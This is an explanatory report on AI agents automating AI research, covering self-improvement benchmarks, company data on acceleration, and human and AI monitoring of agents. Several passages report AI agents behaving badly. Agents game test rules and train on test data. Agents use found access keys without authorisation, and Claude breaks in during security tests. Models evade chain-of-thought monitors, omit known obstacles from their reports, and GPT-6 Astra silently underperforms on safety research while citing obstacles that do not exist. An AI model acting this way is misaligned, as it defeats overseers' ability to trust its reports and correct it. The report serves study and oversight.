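Agents are already good at making small training programs more efficient. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reported results in October for agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent started with a short program that trains a very small language model, and had 100 attempts to improve it on one of nine measures of efficiency. Each attempt allowed up to ten minutes of training on a single chip. The agent could change the model's design, the training schedule and much else, as long as the finished model still predicted text almost as well as the original.

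The table shows the best Opus 5 results on five of the nine measures, each from a separate search. For comparison, it includes an older automatic method that uses no language model and only tunes a fixed list of settings. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

| Measure | Starting program | Settings tuned automatically | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
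| Training text (tokens) | 399 million | 388 million | 152 million |
| Training time | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Calculations per token | 239 million | 100 million | 52 million |
| Peak memory | 44 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.4 GiB |

The best agent cut training time by almost two thirds, while tuning the settings saved only 15%, so the agents were doing more than tuning. Some shrank the model by running the same block of the network several times, an idea that human researchers are also pursuing. A simple method that keeps one program and tests one change at a time came second overall with both models, ahead of several much more elaborate systems. This suggests people haven't yet worked out how best to organise research agents.

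Tricks that work in a ten-minute run could fail in a longer one. To check, Chen, Ge and colleagues gave the agents' discoveries to a new search aimed at model quality, then used the resulting program to train a model for an hour. The model's error on unseen text was about 2% lower than with the original program, at essentially the same model size, so the discoveries carried over at least to a run six times as long. Nobody gave engineers the same 100 attempts, so the scores compare the agents with each other and with the starting program, but not with a skilled person.

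Public speed records are a tougher comparison. In July 2026, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether models with a budget of 100 million tokens could beat the speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat it. Claude Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, but it also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade extensively to find out how much of the improvement was real.

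This gain of about 8% is much smaller than the speedups that Data Science Dojo reported in June. Claude Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small model about 70-fold, and Opus 4.8 about 33-fold. The difference between 8% and 70-fold is probably due more to the starting points than to the models, because a record-holding program has much less room for improvement. AI companies have spent years optimising their main training code, so I expect gains there to be closer to 8%.

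### Training an assistant and reproducing a paper

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is a large part of what AI companies do. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the usual test of whether agents can do it. An agent gets a small base model, one high-end chip and ten hours, and has to choose the data and method itself, with no starter code or human help.

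In the March 2026 version of the *PostTrainBench* paper, the best agent scored 23.2% on average, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents because, as *PostTrainBench* notes, the developers usually used more computing than the agents' ten hours on one chip. Agents did better on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for the official version. That agent dates from late 2025, so current models may do better than the paper's scores. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, and some used access keys they had found to generate data without authorisation.

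A longer run has since come closer to human results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks. The system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had still chosen the goal and the range of changes it could try.

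Reproducing published research is another way to test agents, because the original result gives them a definite target. The MLReplicate benchmark tests whether autonomous systems can reproduce papers that received the outstanding paper award at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the systems are still far from doing so reliably. Agents can already beat a speed record, but they start that task with working code and a time to beat, whereas replicating a paper can mean working out what was done from an incomplete description.

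### How a system improves itself

Most of the successful agents above propose a change, test it, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. An agent that does this to its own code is carrying out a simple form of self-improvement.

The idea is more than 20 years old. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for Der Spiegel, recalls that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change would make it more intelligent. In practice such proofs are extremely hard to construct. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system that borrows from evolution, replaces the proof with a test:

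1. It picks a coding agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The agent edits its own code, for example by adding a tool for searching through files, and so creates a new version.
3. The new version tries to solve problems from two standard programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot.
4. The system uses the scores to decide which versions to keep, then returns to the first step.

The archive branches like a family tree, so the search can return to an older version if a promising line fails. The agent improves only its harness, which is the instructions, tools and other software around the language model. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process stay fixed too.

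Google's AlphaEvolve applies a similar evolutionary search to algorithms. Language models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each one. AlphaEvolve has found faster code for multiplying matrices, which is most of what AI chips do, better ways to schedule work in data centres, and simpler circuits for chips. Google has used these discoveries in its AI infrastructure. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the clearest example so far of AI output feeding back into AI development.

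Another system, AIDE², searches for better research agents by changing their tools and instructions. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the cases in which agents have beaten human experts. The human-designed agent it competes with was already strong. That agent scored higher than six others on 18 machine-learning tasks in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), although the margins between the leaders were small compared with the variation between runs.

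### Why the score matters so much

In all of these systems, the loop is only as good as the test it relies on, a problem that Genewein and colleagues raised. Chen, Wang and Qu found this dependence throughout the 1,250 papers they reviewed, and they rank the possible tests by how trustworthy they are.

Proof checkers are the most reliable way to check an AI's work, since a correct checker never accepts a false proof. Running the code is nearly as good, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and agents eventually learn to game any fixed benchmark. A language model judge can assess almost anything, including an essay, but it makes mistakes that another model can learn to exploit. A model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable test. The loops that have improved the most, such as AlphaEvolve, use tests near the top of this ranking. Chen, Wang and Qu call this a pattern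 in the literature, not a measured law, which seems right because tasks with good tests may also be easier in other ways.

More direct evidence comes from a cited experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside information. The revisions changed less and less, with the amount of new information falling by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. Adding a single outside check in the third round made the revisions more substantial again. Training can make the problem worse if a model rewards itself for answers it is confident in, since this reinforces its most confident mistakes.

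Partway through the experiment, A-Evolve-Training kept setting new records on its internal score, but its results on the external test stopped improving. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This is only one case, and it required an external test, but it shows that an agent can sometimes catch a misleading measure without a person pointing it out.

### Are the remaining obstacles already solved?

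Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles to recursive self-improvement and only need refining. He compares the field to image generation a decade ago, which produced poor pictures then but strikingly realistic ones within a few years. But in July he put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a stake in being right, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems.

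Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, thinks current models lack two abilities. They can't break down a goal as broad as "develop a superintelligence" into useful steps, so people still decide which part of the code to improve. They also aren't good enough at judging their own results, and Yang calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems".

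The best available test of this disagreement is a set of experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for experiments and full internet access. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

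The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions close to the human researchers' but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

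I think these results support Yang's view that agents lack research judgment, but they also suggest that verification is only part of the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. So the agents had fairly good evidence that the work was bad, but they responded by adding caveats to the findings instead of trying a different approach.

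Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own methods. Blind review also has problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

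A bigger limitation is that the models tested are already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiments with Opus 5 and Fable 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, Anthropic still judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers. This is evidence that the gap hadn't closed with the next few models, although it isn't a score on a set task.

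### Questions, scale and generations

A benchmark starts after somebody has decided what to study. Part of that decision is recognising a good proposal, and agents can be tested on that. One benchmark in the survey contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. All twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. It is much harder to test whether an agent can come up with a question worth asking, or notice that the question it is working on no longer matters. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a loop could have an honest and accurate score and still spend all its time on the wrong problem.

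The experiments are also very small. *Auto-Research Arena* uses ten-minute runs on one chip and PostTrainBench allows ten hours, while a company's largest training run can use thousands of chips for months. An agent can test 100 ideas when each takes ten minutes, but it might get only one try at the largest scale. Small runs also don't reliably predict what works at that scale, so the scores could overstate or understate how well agents would do there.

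The benchmarks also don't measure whether gains compound. When the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its harness, the next version starts from the better harness, but the underlying model doesn't improve. *Auto-Research Arena* passes discoveries from one search to another, though the same models do the research each time. In some other systems in the survey, results improve from one campaign to the next without the agents accumulating knowledge of how to do research.

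A proper test would let agents train a new model, put that model in charge of the next round, and repeat this for several generations with the same amount of compute. If each round produced a larger gain than the last, the loop would be accelerating as the mathematical models define it. Academic groups could try this with small models now, but a model small enough for them to train from scratch is probably too weak to do useful research. Data on more capable models would have to come from the AI companies.

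## Records from AI companies on how much faster progress has become

AI companies hold records that no outside experimenter can produce, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published some of theirs. The amount of code AI writes is the easiest thing to count, but coding is only one part of research. The share of research that AI leads covers more of the work, and counts of the tasks that agents finish alone also show how often they fail. The speed at which models gain abilities is closest to what people want to know, since that is what's supposed to be accelerating, but it doesn't show how much of any speed-up AI has caused.

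### Code written by AI

Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Anthropic's research has almost certainly sped up less than its code output, since an equal speedup would mean making a year's progress at the 2024 pace every eight days. In June, Anthropic warned that an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in merged code, overstated the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) noted more generally that code output is hard to convert into research output.

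Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, tried to do the conversion anyway. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding came to take no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would contain twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is too large for this model. Either engineers now need less of the other work for each line of code, or much of the new code does things that weren't worth coding before. A reader of Kwa's post favoured the second explanation, arguing that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't help it find good ones any more often.

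AI also writes most of Google's production code, yet Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, which is another reason not to read much into these counts.

### Research led by AI

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the rest of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a person oversees it. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

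Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work. This lets the company rate a large amount of activity (about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform), but a model may overrate work done by a similar model. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The boundary of AL4 also depends on a judgment about what counts as "most" of a task, and there is no standard method that would let other companies produce comparable numbers.

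Even if the 26% is accurate, Amdahl's law implies that doing that work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this is happening.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This could happen, but the tasks Claude took over between February and August were presumably the easiest to hand over.

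### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the best data on how often agents succeed at real research work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

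The figures differ greatly between types of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Share finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
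| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The last row matters most for the feedback loop because more efficient code lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Agents are still fairly bad at writing such code, but they do better at work that involves less engineering. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, compared with 43% for building research infrastructure.

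OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents can handle, which would make the agents look better, or they may have started giving agents harder tasks, which would make them look worse.

In October, the typical OpenAI researcher ran agents for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth each used $23,000 or more.

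OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, so agents add about as much as expanding the staff by two thirds. The question was hypothetical, but the gain implied by the answers is much smaller than the growth in agent use. Staff were also willing to give up a smaller share of compute than of headcount, which fits the argument that compute limits research more than staffing does.

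People still come up with most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another came up with the main idea without help but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who work on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Infobae also reports complaints that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop". Kirgis and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments.

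An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that the overall pace of progress would probably increase by less than figures like these. OpenAI's capability data support this. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the whole industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI is therefore improving only about 17% faster than the industry trend, despite the 11-fold increase in agent work since May. However, its average includes many months before that increase.

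### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, internal surveys and documents about autonomous research. They also interviewed about 15 key staff and met frequently with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

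METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher number because it added newer models. With only a year of data after the break, a few strong models can change the result noticeably.

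METR's own judgment is less precise than the statistical interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the period before the break.

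METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this means it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The public evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence for the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which removes one obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but also with many other numbers. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little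 effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on this kind of evidence. It objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and pointed to its earlier finding that people are bad at answering such questions.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is the best evidence so far that scarce chips won't soon stop the self-improvement loop, because METR could look at the company's actual experiments. But METR changed its view of these limits several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

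Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, while METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. The conclusions did depend on it, as Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

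Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because much of the evidence can plausibly be read in several ways. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to reconcile it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

There are still good reasons to take the estimate seriously. According to thezvi, METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. McCandlish wrote that many of their conclusions match his own. He also noted that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

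### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is a score for how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

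GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. The first model to produce groundbreaking results on the open mathematical problems OpenAI uses as a test had a loss of about 0.76. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability, but Pachocki notes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

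METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate.

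Much of the sevenfold difference comes from how slowly the loss fell earlier. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, but mostly through post-training and learning to reason step by step, which the loss doesn't measure. So the faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold.

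Part of the pattern may also come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to contain more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the middle of the record would look flatter than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that a measurement problem explains the curve's shape. The blogger thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

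Pachocki explains OpenAI's acceleration very differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. He credits it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's loss data are therefore good evidence that progress in pretraining has sped up, but not that AI has been the main cause.

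### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its October report, which Decrypt covers in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

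Less than two months later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If research effort must keep growing to hold the pace of progress steady, as in the growth model, AI could be supplying much of the extra effort at Google while the index rises in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of the weeks since the October report. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so Google remains the main counterexample to the idea that heavy use of AI has already made progress much faster everywhere.

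### Other explanations for the speed-up

More compute could explain some of the acceleration at OpenAI and Google, since both companies say it contributed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but researchers were adopting Codex and getting more compute at the same time, so it's hard to separate the two effects. METR's finding about Anthropic is stronger because METR checked whether training compute had started to grow faster. Compute growth at the old rate wouldn't explain a change of pace.

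Hiring is a less likely explanation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort already has to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency growing steadily. To double the pace in a year through extra effort alone, a company would need roughly a sixfold increase, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. Hardly any company could recruit and train researchers that fast. At OpenAI, human effort increased most in safety and alignment research, where documented working weeks rose by 77% between January and September.

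A new training method is a more serious alternative explanation, because one has sped up progress before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started training reasoning models. AI can't have been responsible for that, because a year later it was still unclear whether it helped experienced programmers. An acceleration as large as Anthropic's can therefore happen without AI doing the research. However, METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of most of the earlier gain.

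Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies hadn't focused their training on that kind of task, so part of what looks like faster general progress may be faster progress on the tasks companies have chosen to train models for.

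The public index now shows some recent acceleration. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it, as Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year earlier. A gain of 20 points in a year is about 1.4 times the trend, although the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6. This evidence of faster progress doesn't rely on unreleased models or redacted data, but the speed-up is smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic.

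Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects more broadly that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is much messier. Naam used OpenAI's internal data to look at how long a task can be before the company's agents succeed less than 80% of the time. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had suggested. I think this is a good reason not to read METR's doubling as a doubling of general research ability, though it applies less to hacking.

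All three companies also have commercial reasons to make their progress look fast. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR did its work, and investors like fast progress. OpenAI sells the coding agents whose usefulness it reports. But companies also have reasons to play down an acceleration, since it can bring stricter safeguards and more attention from regulators. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Its estimate is more trustworthy than a company's own, but Anthropic decided which of the supporting evidence the public could see.

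### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes a sufficiently large speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

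So the announcement meant that Anthropic expected enough acceleration to start treating the risk as real. It didn't mean that Claude could build its successor alone, or that Anthropic had found proof that its current models had caused a dramatic acceleration. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

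Acting on a forecast makes sense because a company that waits for clear proof may have little time left to respond. It also addresses METR's complaint in May that Anthropic's earlier risk report had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. But outsiders have even less to check than they do with METR's assessment. They would need to know how capable Anthropic expects its next models to be, and how much it expects those models to speed up work on their successors.

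## Audits and tests of whether people can still check the work

People could lose control of AI development without any model resisting them. It would be enough for agents to produce more work than people have time to read, leading companies to give the reading to other agents too. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving toward this situation deliberately. They intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI, and there aren't enough people to watch that many agents.

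Piper describes the job of a research chief a few years from now. Hundreds of thousands of agents work on the next model, and the chief reads an AI-written report on the results. Before the chief has finished, the next report arrives, describing two years of work done in two weeks, and the chief can't easily tell whether that's true.

Piper's dates are a little early. She calls this the plan for next spring, but she also quotes OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, which is March 2028. The head of any large company also relies on summaries, but they come from employees, who have different faults and can report each other. Relying on a thousand copies of one model is riskier because they are likely to share the same blind spot.

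By a rough estimate, researchers could quickly run out of time to review agents' work. In October the typical OpenAI researcher ran agents for a total of 5.7 workdays every day. If checking takes a tenth as long as the work, it already fills more than half of the researcher's day. Another elevenfold rise, like the one between May and October, would bring it to 50 hours a day.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta writing in a personal capacity, describe a related problem in their September paper. As people withdraw from research, they may lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). The loss of expertise is probably harder to reverse, because a company can order its staff to read more but can't quickly replace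 researchers who have stopped practising.

Chan and colleagues want stronger safety requirements, closer supervision of data centres that run automated AI research, and emergency plans for different speeds of progress. They want to prepare now because it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins (quoted in IT之家's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进*, 2026).

### AI that checks AI

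Dawn Song of Meta, one of the paper's authors, told reporters that companies already need AI to monitor agents because people can't keep up. OpenAI has built such a system, which covers all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. When the system flags something, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

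Pausing when in doubt is a good default. The compute required also looks manageable, since it grows only in proportion to the agents' work. Staff time is a tighter limit. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its busiest internal platform, and one agent in a hundred raises a flag each day. At 30 minutes per flag, about 19 people could handle them. If every agent raised one flag a day, the company would need almost 1,900. The monitor therefore has to raise few enough flags for people to keep up, but raising fewer flags usually means missing more problems.

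The volume of records made it hard for Anthropic to find every break-in by Claude during security tests. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic admits in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident in those transcripts, which they came across while assembling material for METR.

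Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need nearly 400 working years to read them all. Claude found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about similar incidents, but rediscovering known cases doesn't show how often Claude would miss an unfamiliar one.

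The reviewing model also needs informative evidence. Developers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but one of the main ways of checking its behaviour had become weaker. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this kind of monitoring has no good substitute at present, according to the newsletter Transformer.

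Testing has a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this limited what its results could show. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, shows still more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work. Such omissions matter a lot for Piper's research chief, who would have little besides those reports to rely on.

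### Worse work on safety research

On August 20, 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first noticed that the model was doing strangely bad work on safety research. Staff saw it add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One researcher's project on evaluating sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model.

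OpenAI tested whether the apparent purpose of a coding task affected how much of it GPT-6 Astra completed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, each task had two versions with the same technical content. The variable and function names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

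OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see where the gap came from.

| Runs included in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss those runs, and OpenAI's monitors did miss most of the cases its staff had noticed. Ethical doubt was a much better warning sign, but it may not be the cause, since the runs with doubts may also have involved the most sensitive tasks.

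In everyday use, Astra's reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold help without telling the user, in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These low rates are probably underestimates, because in the experiment Astra often did less without writing down any such decision.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Many of the tasks, such as training a model to evade a monitor, can look harmful out of context, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, suggests that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to make them refuse openly.

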